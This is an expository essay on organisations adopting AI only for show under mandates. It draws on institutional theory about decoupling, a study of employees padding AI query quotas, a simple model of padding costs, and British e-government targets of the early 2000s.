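# Symbolic compliance with mandates to adopt AI

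## What it means to adopt AI for show

Symbolic compliance means formally meeting a demand, to satisfy whoever made it, without making the change it was meant to produce. Sociologists have studied it in schools, hospitals and companies since the 1970s. It now happens with AI when a government, head office or board orders an institution to use the technology, and the institution buys a system, announces it, counts its users and goes on working as before.

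*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text of every query that staff at a large medical-device company in China typed into an internal AI assistant. In the first month, when use was voluntary, only 14.8% of employees tried it. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month, with a formal warning for a first miss and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated misses. Employees sent exactly 200 queries in 12% of the months in which they used the tool, and more than 220 in only 5%. About 31% of the queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work. This is gaming, which means raising the measured quantity without the result it stands for. But the order also brought in new users, and by the end of June 59% of staff had tried the assistant at least once.

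### Mandates, legitimacy and pressure

An AI mandate is an instruction from a higher authority to adopt or use AI, with or without a penalty for ignoring it. For example, a mayor's letter telling every town department that it must be using AI by December is a mandate even if it mentions no penalty.

The office stands to gain or lose legitimacy, which Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, define as "the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system". Here, that means the people it depends on regard it as a proper, up-to-date office. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that people accept without having looked at them lately from those that people have examined and found proper. Shoppers simply accept a long-standing food company, but it has to keep satisfying the food inspector. The permits office has the first kind of legitimacy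 if the mayor likes hearing about "AI-assisted permits" and never watches a clerk at work.

A technology can earn this credit without being very useful. Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed in *Institutionalized Organizations*, one of the articles that began this line of research, that accepted techniques make an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern" whether or not they are efficient. One of their examples is econometric analysis, which reassures investors even if nobody reads or believes it. If the plan fails, managers can also point to the analysis as proof that they were prudent. An AI strategy could reassure investors and protect managers in the same way.

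Organisations face several kinds of pressure to look modern. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) identifies three sources of institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from rules and dependence, such as the permits office's dependence on the mayor for its budget. Mimetic pressure is copying under uncertainty. Nobody in the office knows which tools work, so it buys the chatbot that the next town bought. Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards. The permits managers' association teaches AI on its training course, and new managers arrive sure that a good office uses it.

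The three pressures can act on one organisation together. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells DiMaggio and Powell's example of WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration cut the station's funding, the station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and consultants advised it to replace its small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. An AI mandate puts coercive pressure on the office that receives it, but the mayor may have issued it because other mayors were issuing theirs.

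### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan used the term "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes on paper) and its daily work. Broadly, organisations decouple the two when an outside demand conflicts with the needs of the work.

In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out in daily work. For example, a permits office has a policy that an AI tool screens every application, but the clerks still read each one by hand instead. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve its stated purpose. For example, the office screens every application with the tool to shorten waiting times, but they stay the same because the delay was always in the site visits.

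Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that means-ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential than policy-practice decoupling, because outsiders now press organisations harder to do what their policies promise. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, make a similar argument about growing monitoring. They cite the British police, whose adoption of part-time working only marginally increased the number of part-time posts. Software makes such monitoring easy. Once a system logs each query by name, staff can no longer ignore the order unnoticed, but they can still follow it to the letter with pointless queries, as an employee at the medical-device company did by typing the same question until the total reached 200.

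Scholars do not quite agree on whether means-ends decoupling requires anyone to know about it. Jabbouri and colleagues apply the term to sincere efforts that miss their goal. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), who review four decades of research in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, give the example of a university that fully implements a quality-monitoring system while knowing that it measures quality badly. They also leave open whether an organisation is decoupling if its members believe they are doing what the policy requires. Knowledge matters for symbolic compliance because it means settling for the form of compliance. Since motives are hard to observe, the better test is what people do once they know the policy is not working.

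### Three forms of hollow deployment

Hollow deployment is an umbrella term for three possible results of a mandate to adopt AI. A ceremonial system exists and appears in reports but has little or no part in the work. For example, a permits office pays for forty licences to a drafting assistant, but its clerks still write their letters from the old templates. An inflated claim overstates how an organization uses AI, as when the office's website promises "AI-powered decisions" but the AI is only a search box. An unowned deployment is a system for which no named person or unit is responsible. For example, software sorts the office's incoming applications, but the manager who bought it has left, and when it sends an application for a hospital extension to the wrong queue, nobody knows who may switch it off.

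These forms overlap, and an organization usually has to make inflated claims about a ceremonial system to keep it presentable. Inflated claims by companies are called AI washing, by analogy with greenwashing. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of Chinese firms, treats AI washing as a case of decoupling. Unowned deployments differ from the other forms because people may use them every day. Responsibility for them is only nominal, and they can do more damage than an idle system.

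None of these states has to last. The gap between policy and practice can close later, which is called recoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of American employers that set up equal-opportunity structures largely for appearance. The people hired into those structures tried to do the job, and the structures ended up changing practice. The same thing would happen if the permits office appointed an "AI coordinator" to please the mayor, and she spent the spring sitting with the clerks until half of them found a use for the drafting assistant.

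### Four things that look like it

Low use of a system that somebody reported as adopted can have several explanations, and only one of them is symbolic compliance.

| What it is | In the permits office | Observable sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic compliance | The office reports a screening tool; clerks screen by hand | Activity follows the reporting calendar or stops at the target, and later steps in the work do not change |
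| Honest failure | Clerks rely on the tool for six months, it misreads floor plans, the office drops it | A dated record of the problem, followed by a repair, a narrower use or a shutdown |
| Slow learning | A few clerks use the tool well, most have barely started | Use grows between deadlines as well as before them, and some people go far past the target |
| Open refusal | The manager writes to the mayor that the tool is unsafe and the office will not use it | A written objection with a name on it |
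| Fraud | The office bills the state for AI screening that never ran | A statement its maker knew to be false, and someone who paid or decided on the strength of it |

Slow learning is the hardest to tell apart from symbolic compliance, because on any single day both look like an official system that few people use. Organisations can also use slow learning as an excuse. Meyer and Rowan list the promise of reform among the ways of handling a mismatch between structure and work, in which an organisation admits that the present is unworkable and promises improvement. A pilot that is always about to expand fits that description. Only observations over time can separate the two, and even then both can be present in one workplace, as they were at the medical-device company, where new users kept arriving while the counts clustered at 200.

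Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise Christine Oliver's list of five possible responses to institutional pressure, which are conforming, compromising, avoiding, defying and manipulating, or trying to change the demand itself. Open refusal is defiance. According to Meyer and Rowan, an organisation that rejects a ceremonial requirement gives up a source of resources and stability. But open refusal is far more useful to whoever gave the order, who learns that something is wrong. When individual clerks refuse quietly, the mayor learns nothing and can't tell their refusal from symbolic compliance by the office.

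The line between ceremony and fraud is less settled. Meyer and Rowan held that the confidence and good faith that ceremony produces are "in no way fraudulent", because people who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Boxenbaum and Jonsson are harsher, arguing that an organisation that decouples must avoid close inspection or be exposed as a fraud. Much depends on what the organisation claims. "We have adopted AI" is vague enough to be true of an office with one unused licence, while "our AI screened 4,000 applications in May" is true or false, and the person who wrote it probably knew which. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also cite a company whose compliance programme, which existed mainly for show, hid unsound sales practices. These spread until outsiders noticed and the company lost the legitimacy that the programme had brought.

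### Orders to adopt and orders to govern

In the spring the permits office gets a second letter, from the ministry. The office must list every AI system it uses or plans to use in an AI use-case inventory, name an official who answers for each one, and have a person check any refusal that a system recommends. This order to govern AI conflicts with the mayor's order to adopt it, because each additional system is a success to report to the mayor but also brings more paperwork and another thing that can go wrong.

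Research that applies institutional theory to AI has mostly dealt with how AI is governed. For *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies and consulted 21 experts. Their examples of coercive pressure include data-protection law and procurement rules, and their examples of normative pressure include norms of fairness, transparency and accountability. These pressures affect how an agency uses AI but give it little reason to start. Another review, Horneber's *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2025), finds both kinds of decoupling in this area: organisations write policies for responsible AI but do not carry them out, or carry them out but miss the goal.

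Organizations can also comply symbolically with rules on governing AI. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that growing regulatory pressure goes together with more committees, frameworks and reporting systems, without a matching gain in control over what gets deployed. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) offers some evidence on how this might happen, from practitioners who rated regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They rated human oversight and telling users that they are dealing with an AI as valuable and mostly easy to do. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management, which mainly serve auditors and regulators, as a lot of work for little effect. People who see a requirement that way will probably just fill in the form.

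An office that adopts AI only for show in response to the mayor's letter makes it harder to answer the ministry's letter honestly. It cannot name a responsible official for a system that nobody owns. It must either list the drafting assistant that no clerk opens or admit to the mayor that no clerk opens it. If it lists the assistant, an inspector may spend a day on it that would have been better spent on the sorting software. Evidence on how often this happens is poor because of the nature of the subject.

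### Why the evidence is hard to get

The people who report adoption gain from reporting it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 1998 study by James Westphal and Edward Zajac in which companies' market value rose when they adopted an approved practice, whether or not they carried it out. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* cites recent work by Liu and Li showing that symbolic claims about AI help firms get bank loans. The permits office has a budget to protect, and the mayor, who ordered the programme and would like it to have worked, is not eager to inspect it. Meyer and Rowan observed long ago that boards, accrediting agencies and governments tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value.

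An organisation's emphatic claims to have adopted AI are therefore weak evidence that it has. Boxenbaum and Jonsson review one study which found that the organisations that proclaimed a change most fervently were those that had not made it, and another which found that organisations whose practices differ from their stated policies try to conceal the difference.

An office where one clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up emails can truthfully report that it uses AI, so a "yes" on a survey may reveal little. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes AI use, where a firm applies AI in at least one function, from AI integration, where AI is part of recurring processes. It warns against merging official statistics and surveys into one index because their definitions differ. A related problem arises in universities, where written policy often fails to determine what teachers do. *Academics and Generative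 AI* (2025) proposes indirect questions to reveal gaps between policy and practice.

Each kind of research covers a different part of adopting AI for show. Institutional theory predicts where gaps between policy and practice should appear, and case studies of government programmes follow particular orders from announcement to result. Fieldworkers observe what caseworkers, police officers and judges do with a system, but only in a few places at a time. Usage logs record every query but don't show whether anybody needed the answer. Surveys cover many workplaces but depend on what people will admit. Other researchers compare companies' claims with records of what the companies did, or audit official lists of AI systems for entries that are missing, vague or out of date. Studies of oversight rules examine what the official who is supposed to supervise a system is able to see and stop.

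## What institutional theory predicts

Institutional theory, a branch of organisation studies, grew out of articles by Meyer and Rowan (1977) and DiMaggio and Powell (1983). Its founders wrote about schools, hospitals and broadcasters, so applying it to AI extends the theory. But it predicts symbolic compliance from features of the mandate and the organisation that anyone can check in advance.

### From legitimacy to decoupling

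Meyer and Rowan define a rationalised myth as a widely held rule about the proper way to reach some goal, which sounds purely technical and which no single organisation feels free to reject. Such a myth may be true, but organisations follow it without checking. A company may adopt personality tests, for example, without finding out whether they pick better employees. The claim that a modern office uses AI also sounds technical, but it is much more disputed than the claim that a hospital needs doctors. Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, argues that the rules and standards around AI were still thin, and that a field with thin rules can move fast but is more open to dispute. An office under an AI mandate may therefore be conforming to a belief that its own staff do not share, which should make empty conformity more likely than it was in schools when Meyer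 and Rowan wrote in 1977.

An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival. Part of the gain comes through vocabulary. People can say that "the engineers" will solve a problem without knowing who the engineers are or what exactly they will do, and a manager can say in the same way that the AI team will clear the backlog. Organisations also benefit from using outside measures of worth. Where nobody can tell what a department contributes, accountants value it at its price in the outside world, and prizes and famous names also serve as evidence of worth. An office that reports how many licences it bought, and from which well-known supplier, is offering that kind of evidence.

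The structure then interferes with the work. Some of it costs money without improving the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, gains prestige and perhaps grants, but gets less teaching for its money. Accepted rules are also general, so a curriculum that a government orders for every school may not suit the pupils in a particular one. Rules can also conflict, as the mayor's and the ministry's letters do in the permits office.

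An organisation whose work does not fit a rule it is expected to follow could refuse the rule, cut itself off from outsiders who would notice, admit the mismatch openly, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan think each of these would lose it support, and that the stable solution is to keep its formal structure separate from its actual work. Managers leave the work to professionals without watching it closely. They define goals as activities, so that a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, and they avoid collecting data on results. Staff resolve practical conflicts among themselves.

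Boxenbaum and Jonsson give an example from Swedish Rail, where Brunsson and Olsen studied a radical reform. Managers expected near chaos, but the trains and the operational supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. The operating departments had accepted the reform quite willingly because it hardly affected them.

Separation lasts only without close inspection, so Meyer and Rowan predict that such organisations will inspect as little as possible or turn inspection into a ritual. Higher authorities often avoid inspection too. Meyer and Rowan note that the American federal government of the 1970s evaluated social programmes that states and local authorities managed, but usually not the ones it controlled completely. Head offices that order AI adoption should therefore rarely test whether it helped. Meyer and Rowan's hospitals could ignore the data, but AI tools automatically record who uses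 them every day. A hollow AI programme should therefore have plenty of figures on logins, licences and people trained, but few on errors, waiting times or hours saved.

They do not expect this everywhere. They place organisations along a line, from those whose products outsiders can judge to those whose products outsiders must take on trust. Buyers can inspect a car and courts can condemn it, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. By this reasoning, a warehouse that routes parcels with AI will soon find out whether the parcels arrive, while a department that drafts strategy papers with it may never find out whether the papers are any good. Organisations can also move along this line. By their account, American schools once gave fairly specific training under strict tests of efficiency, then drifted towards handing out certificates.

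### Dependence, uncertainty and unclear goals

DiMaggio and Powell put forward a dozen hypotheses about which organisations will come to resemble each other, and those on dependence, uncertainty and goals bear most directly on AI. They predict that the more an organisation depends on another, the more it will grow to resemble it. If a ministry funds two hundred town offices and orders them all to adopt AI, their AI strategies should look much the same, and much like the ministry's own. They also predict that organisations will model themselves on others they believe to be successful when their goals are ambiguous or when they do not understand how their means lead to results. An office meets both conditions when a mayor tells it to use AI but not what for, because its goal is unclear and it cannot foresee how the technology will affect its work.

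The research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review supports the theory's claim about copying, since it finds that organisations imitate others that are similar, successful or prestigious. Still and Strang, for example, found that an elite bank comparing its practices with those of other firms chose to imitate highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. If organisations buy AI in the same way, reputation and personal contacts will influence their choices more than test results will.

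Similarity alone does not show that compliance is symbolic, though, because an office can copy something useful. The prediction of symbolic compliance also depends on Meyer and Rowan's claim that organisations in an industry have similar formal structures but differ a good deal in what they do. In 1987 Meyer and two colleagues found some support for this claim in American school systems, which were more uniform at the higher levels of administration than at the lower ones, closer to the teaching. The AI equivalent would be agencies with nearly identical AI strategies whose caseworkers work in as many different ways as before.

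In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi describe how organisations can become alike by actually using AI. An AI tool learns from the pooled data of all its customers and suggests what suits the average one. For example, when someone types "I hope" in an email, the tool suggests "this finds you well", and if enough people accept the suggestion, their emails become more alike. Endacott and Leonardi call this endogenous isomorphism because it works from inside the organisation, without pressure from a mayor or a competitor.

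The chapter is theoretical and has one illustration, from scheduling software, so the effect is still mostly hypothetical. But it suggests a way to tell real use from symbolic adoption. Offices that work with the same tool should produce increasingly similar letters and schedules over the months, while offices that merely own it will have matching strategies but letters as varied as before. To test this, a researcher would need old letters for comparison and would have to rule out a new shared template as the cause.

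### When compliance turns symbolic

Christine Oliver describes five responses to pressure, ranging from conforming to manipulating, and predicts when an organisation will choose each. Conformity is likelier when the organisation expects to gain legitimacy or efficiency from it, and when it depends heavily on whoever makes the demand. Resistance is likelier when several parties make incompatible demands, or when the demand conflicts with the organisation's own goals. Symbolic compliance falls somewhere in the middle of the range, though scholars disagree about where. Oliver counts hiding behind a front of compliance as avoidance, while Boxenbaum and Jonsson, following the sociologist W. Richard Scott, say that compromise can take the form of decoupling. An office that depends on the mayor too much to refuse an AI mandate, but expects too little from the tool to conform in earnest, will often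 choose one of these middle responses.

Conflicting demands make it easier for an organisation to respond to each in a different way. Brunsson argues that organisations meet some demands with talk, others with decisions and others with action. The permits office could give the mayor a speech about AI and the ministry a policy document, while its clerks handle applicants' requests as before.

Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of American employers highlights how a mandate is worded. Civil-rights law forbade discrimination but barely defined compliance, dealt more with procedures than with results, and was weakly enforced. Employers responded by creating special offices, appointing officers and writing policies, and so played a large part in defining compliance. Edelman later found that courts came to defer to these structures. An order to "embrace AI" is even vaguer because it does not identify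 a wrong to avoid.

According to the studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson collect, organisations also decouple more when they face strong coercion, and more still when they distrust whoever applies it. Yet Marquis and Qian found that companies with close ties to the government were reluctant to decouple if those ties meant that officials might monitor them. The two findings are consistent if the risk of decoupling is greatest when strong coercion comes from someone who will not monitor compliance.

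In their 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities, Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters sought efficiency gains, while later ones mainly sought legitimacy. Similarly, Westphal and Zajac found that companies that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for chief executives were less likely to put them into practice. In 2009, however, Kennedy and Fiss found that early and late adopters alike hoped for both efficiency and legitimacy.

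Late adopters of AI also get a far better tool than early ones did, so an office that held off until 2026 may have been waiting for something worth having. Late adoption should predict symbolic compliance only where the mandate prompted the adoption. *Institutional Theory (IT) and Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)*, a theoretical essay that combines this literature with research on how innovations spread, leaves open whether pressure works differently on early and late adopters of AI. It also raises the possibility that systems with visible results, such as public chatbots, spread faster under professional pressure. If so, an office that wants credit for little effort has a reason to start with a chatbot on its home page.

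These writers mostly deal with policy-practice decoupling, whereas Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* stresses means-ends decoupling. Wijen's *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014) uses voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade to explain why a remedy for policy-practice decoupling can cause means-ends decoupling. Wijen calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what its members do, telling what causes what, and measuring the results. Members of an opaque field can easily pretend to comply, or fail to comply because they do not know how. So the people who run the standard write precise and uniform rules, attach strong incentives, and teach everyone the same best practices.

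These measures produce compliance, but they can defeat the purpose of the rules, because the rules leave no room to adapt to local conditions. Critics of Fairtrade reported that, according to small farmers, enforcing its ban on child labour could lower a family's income and with it the children's chances of going to school. Wijen concludes that closing the gap between policy and practice in such a field may widen the gap between means and ends, and that closing the second gap may widen the first.

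AI use at work is opaque in all the ways Wijen lists. Managers cannot easily see how people use it, whether it caused an improvement, or how large the improvement was. A vague mandate therefore leaves staff free to do nothing, while a quota encourages pointless queries like those at the medical-device company. Wijen suggests that rule designers can reduce this trade-off if they consider the whole system, get adopters to take the goal as their own, and allow local versions. For AI, that might mean letting each team choose one task and report what happened, though such reports are also easier to fake. His paper is conceptual, and he describes the evidence on what sustainability standards achieve as inconclusive, since some studies find benefits while others find little or no benefit, or even harm.

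### Six conditions

These arguments yield six conditions under which an AI mandate should produce hollow adoption. A researcher could check for each condition before looking at how the mandate turned out.

| Condition | How to establish it beforehand | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague goal | The order names AI but no task that it should improve | Work changes as much under open-ended orders as under orders that name a task |
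| Countable target | The order sets a number of users, queries or systems | Counts spread smoothly past the target, and results improve with them |
| Weak inspection | Nobody from outside the unit looks at the work itself | Units that inspectors visit and units that they never visit put the tool to equal use |
| Late adoption | The organisation had not tried AI until the order came | Late starters bring their systems into daily work as often as early ones |
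| No budget or owner | The order brings no money for training and names no responsible person | Systems without money or an owner last as long in daily work as the others |
| Little local need | Staff cannot name a task for the tool when somebody asks them before the order | Units with little to gain use it as much, and as well, as units with a lot to gain |

Weak inspection probably has the best support. It is central to Meyer and Rowan's argument, and the evidence includes the work on government ties and a survey of 302 senior financial executives. Those who felt strong pressure from customers, suppliers or shareholders were less likely to keep their company's ethics code separate from its strategic decisions. On ownership, Fiss and Zajac found decoupling least likely in companies where powerful and committed people cared about implementation. The part of that condition about money is more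 inference than finding. If an order comes without money for training, staff have to learn without being given time for it. On local need, Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that organisations decouple more often when they do not fully believe that a practice works. Doubting a practice is similar to having no use for it, though an office can believe in a tool and still not need it.

The six conditions do not all lead to the same result. Vague goals and weak inspection should produce ceremonial systems and inflated claims, since nobody has defined real use and nobody checks for it. A countable target should produce gaming, and close counting makes this worse. A missing owner should produce an unowned deployment, even if staff use the system heavily. Adding the conditions into one score would blur these differences. The conditions also tend to occur together, because an office with little need for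 AI is likely to start late and set aside no money for it. To separate their effects, a researcher needs mandates that differ in only one respect, such as the same demand from two ministries, only one of which sends inspectors.

### The economists' explanation

Much of this behaviour can be explained without reference to legitimacy. The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in the 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* that organisations often reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote people for research. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalised this idea in 1991. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can serve the employer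 better than a bonus.

A small model in the same spirit shows how this works with an AI quota. Suppose that a worker has u queries a month that really help with the job. The employer demands T queries. Each padded query costs the worker c in time and tedium, and missing the target costs F. A worker whose u falls short of T can pad the difference or take the penalty, and padding is the cheaper choice when

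c(T − u) < F.

A realistic example can use the medical-device company's fine of 200 yuan. That is about 2% of average monthly pay, so a minute of an average employee's time is worth roughly one yuan. Pasting in an old question might take twelve seconds, worth 0.2 yuan. If the system blocks repeats, inventing a new question each time might take three minutes, worth 3 yuan. The example assumes that the worker has 70 useful queries a month and compares a target of 200 queries with a target of 100.

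| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padded queries needed | 130 | 30 |
| Padding pays if each query costs less than | 1.54 yuan | 6.67 yuan |
| Cost of padding at 0.2 yuan a query | 26 yuan, so the worker pads | 6 yuan, so the worker pads |
| Cost of padding at 3 yuan a query | 390 yuan, so the worker takes the fine | 90 yuan, so the worker pads |

If padding takes little effort, a worker with 70 useful queries pads the log to meet a target of either 100 or 200. The employer sees twice as many queries under the higher target, but padding makes up 65% of them, compared with 30% under the lower one, so the lower target wastes less. If padding is a nuisance, the worker accepts the fine at 200 and logs only the 70 useful queries, but pads at 100 because the gap is small enough to fake. A modest quota can therefore lead people to pad who would have ignored a harsh one, which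 makes their logs less accurate. The model also predicts that query counts will cluster exactly at the target, since padding beyond it takes effort and brings no benefit. Gong and colleagues found this pattern at 200.

The model is too simple in some ways that matter. It treats u as fixed, but an order to use AI may lead people to find new uses. Workers who find it easier to come up with another useful query than a padded one will do so, so making padding more tedious will lead some people to learn and others to pay the fine. F also includes more than the fine, since an employee hoping for promotion may fear a formal warning more than losing 200 yuan.

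When there is no penalty (F = 0), nobody in the model pads anything, but institutional theorists still expect symbolic compliance because approval is worth having. An economist can answer by counting the mayor's approval as part of F. The two accounts then look much alike, since dependence raises F, weak inspection lowers c, and little local need lowers u. They still differ on whether the employer is fooled. Holmström and Milgrom's employer wants real output, suffers from poor measurement, and would welcome a better measure if it cost little. Meyer and Rowan expect the employer to decline one, because a close look at results would embarrass the head office as well as the branch. Someone could test this directly by offering a number of head offices a free evaluation of how their AI mandate affected waiting times or error rates, and counting how many accept.

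### Whether the theory can be refuted

Institutional theorists can find a label for almost any outcome of a mandate. If staff ignore the AI tool, the label is policy-practice decoupling. If they use it heavily and nothing improves, it is means-ends decoupling. If they ignore it at first and later use it well, it is recoupling. If they use it well from the start, they are labeled early adopters seeking efficiency.

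Boxenbaum and Jonsson concede a version of this complaint about isomorphism. They write that after three decades of research, scholars have not settled in what respect organisations should become similar, or how to measure it, and that the idea needs more work before evidence could falsify it. They cite a study of British public organisations by Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, which found a high degree of isomorphism when it measured compliance with the pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also warn against assuming that structures always spread because they confer legitimacy. Many organisations may adopt the same structure simply because a state subsidy makes it cheap, and this could be why town offices buy AI licences at a ministry's discount.

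Stating the conditions in advance answers part of the charge. If offices with a vague order, no inspectors and no use for the tool used it as well as everybody else, the predictions would have failed, whatever label was applied afterwards. The claim about motives is still open to the charge, because low use in an office that meets all six conditions is what the theory predicts but would also be expected if the tool were bad.

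In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations to study why firms separate policy from practice. They found that firms under identical pressures did so in different ways and for different reasons. Where managers knew much more than outsiders, they faked compliance on purpose, according to how they saw their own interests. What Crilly and colleagues call muddling through occurred where stakeholders wanted incompatible things. The gap between policy and practice then emerged without anyone planning it, and its shape depended on how far managers agreed in their reading of the situation.

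The permits office with its two letters could easily be muddling. Some clerks think the ministry's paperwork has put the drafting assistant on hold, others think the mayor wants it running, and the manager has not decided. An audit makes sense for an office that is faking compliance, but it would add another demand on a muddling office, which needs the mayor and the ministry to agree. Interviews can partly distinguish faking from muddling, though people who fake have every reason to say they were muddling. A gap between talk and practice can also open because the talk is so familiar. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite work by Gondo and Amis on how, once the language around an accepted practice is well established, what people do can stop matching it without anyone noticing, and "we use AI for that" is now a very familiar sentence.

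Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, raise two objections to Wijen, one of which is that means-ends decoupling is not decoupling at all. In their view, an organisation that keeps a policy for show has a legitimacy problem, which pressure from people who check can fix, whereas one that faithfully does something useless has a technical problem and needs better tools or a better design. If every clerk runs every application through an AI screening tool and the queue does not get shorter, the first suspect should therefore be the tool or the choice of task. Calling the result symbolic adds nothing unless people knew that it was failing and carried on for the sake of the report. Still, Haack and Schoeneborn go too far in separating the two problems. Wijen's point that a remedy for one gap can open the other holds whatever the gaps are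 called, and a quota on queries is an example.

Their other objection is that Wijen's trade-off is too static. A company that publicly promises to close the gap between its policies and its conduct can become "morally entrapped", because critics can now hold it to the promise. Its practice then changes to match what it first said only for show. Sauder and Espeland saw a related change in American law schools, where staff at first thought it acceptable to keep the published rankings separate from their work, but over time came to police themselves by them. Haack and Schoeneborn also point to Tilcsik's study of a post-communist government agency, where practices that began as ritual became real.

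Meyer and Rowan described the separation of policy from practice as a stable solution, while Haack and Schoeneborn, and the researchers they cite, regard it as a phase that may pass. Which happens may depend partly on what the organisation said. "We are embracing AI" commits nobody, but if an organisation promises that "by June our assistant will draft every standard letter", a journalist or a union can ask about it in July. Haack and Schoeneborn also repeat a doubt that Tolbert and Zucker raised in 1996 about whether a structure can keep its symbolic power once everybody knows that it changes nothing. If a whole town knows this about its AI strategy, the strategy will not earn the mayor much credit, and the office then has to make the system work or drop it.

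However, if an unused system may always come into use later, no amount of disuse can count against the hopeful version of the theory, which is the same complaint as before. To test this version, a researcher has to choose a period in advance, perhaps two years from the announcement, and classify as hollow any system that still plays no part in the work when the period ends.

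## Case studies of government programmes, from e-government to language models

Institutional theorists disagree about whether organisations fake compliance on purpose or drift into it. Case studies help because a researcher can trace the sequence of events from a mandate's announcement to its result, and sometimes ask the people involved what they intended. They can't show how common hollow adoption is, because researchers and auditors seldom pick cases at random and tend to choose programmes that are large, unusual or already in trouble. The longest record concerns websites and online services, which governments ordered their offices to adopt well before they began requiring AI.

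### Britain's target for 2005

By 1999 the British government had promised that people would be able to conduct a quarter of their dealings with it electronically by 2002, half by 2005 and all by 2008. In 2000 Tony Blair, the prime minister, brought the final date forward to the end of 2005. According to *Government on the Web*, a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, the 25% target made a wide range of agencies notice what the web could do, and the government had already largely met it.

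The National Audit Office's *Better Public Services through e-government* (2002) reported that 274 of 520 central government services were online in November 2001. Most of these only gave information, such as how to apply for a passport, and very few let people complete an application. The report warned that departments could meet the target by putting every service online and still gain little if citizens did not use them. It suggested adding a measure of take-up.

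Most departments had no baseline against which to measure an improvement, and the National Audit Office's *Government on the Web II* (2002) found that nobody was collecting data centrally on the use of government websites. This fits Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations with a gap between structure and work would avoid data on results. The auditors' frankness and the ministers' response fit it less well. In June 2003 Douglas Alexander, the minister for the Cabinet Office, told the House of Commons that 63% of services were "e-enabled" and that the government had recently added a requirement for certain key services to reach high levels of use. An opposition member replied that only one in ten citizens had used the government's online services (Hansard, 2003).

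Councils handled about 80% of the public's transactions with government, and they had their own measure, Best Value Performance Indicator 157. It was the percentage of a council's dealings with the public that it could handle electronically. Phone calls counted if the person who took them could look up or update records on a computer, as Lord Rooker, a minister, explained in a written answer in Hansard (2003). A resident's call about a missed bin collection therefore counted as an electronic service if the clerk could check the collection round on a screen.

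This definition was defensible, because two fifths of the population still had no internet access at home in 2007, and a clerk who can see the file gives a caller a better answer. But it also let a council raise its score without putting anything on the web. According to Lord Rooker's answer, English councils counted 35.4% of their services as online, apparently as of March 2002, and expected to reach 99.8% by March 2006. The answer also reported that Socitm, an association of public-sector IT managers, had found only ten councils in the United Kingdom with a "transactional" website, where residents could do several things such as pay a bill and check what council tax they owed.

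At the end of 2005 the average English council reported 97%. In the same year Socitm rated only 38 of the country's 468 council websites, or 8%, as transactional, according to Olphert and Damodaran (2007), in *An evaluation of the information content of local authority websites*. Olphert and Damodaran also tested Socitm's top twenty sites with volunteers from several universities. They searched by keyword for what a disabled visitor would want to know about access to local tourist sites, and found something relevant on only half of the websites. Few people were using such services. Olphert and Damodaran cite 2004 figures from the consultancy Accenture, according to which about 20% of British citizens had looked up government information online and 3% had submitted a form. In Norway the shares were 56% and 20%.

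The councils seem to have been open about what they were doing. eGov's *e-Government take-up assistance from ODOM and Local Directgov* (2006), an item in a trade magazine, drew on councils' returns to the central government and concluded that most had not treated demand for the new services as a strategic priority. It called this "understandable in the run-up to December 2005". The central government was running a £675 million programme, according to Hansard (2004), to make services available by a set date, and councils delivered the availability it measured.

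This looks more like means-ends decoupling than a policy that nobody carried out. The people in charge had plenty of warning, both from the auditors and from the Department of Trade and Industry, which complained in a report of "a slight whiff of unreality in the electronic government agenda". The department also objected that the government was putting too many services online to meet targets, according to Accountancy Age's *Government's online goals judged off-key*. The central government amended its own target, but most councils made take-up a priority only after the deadline.

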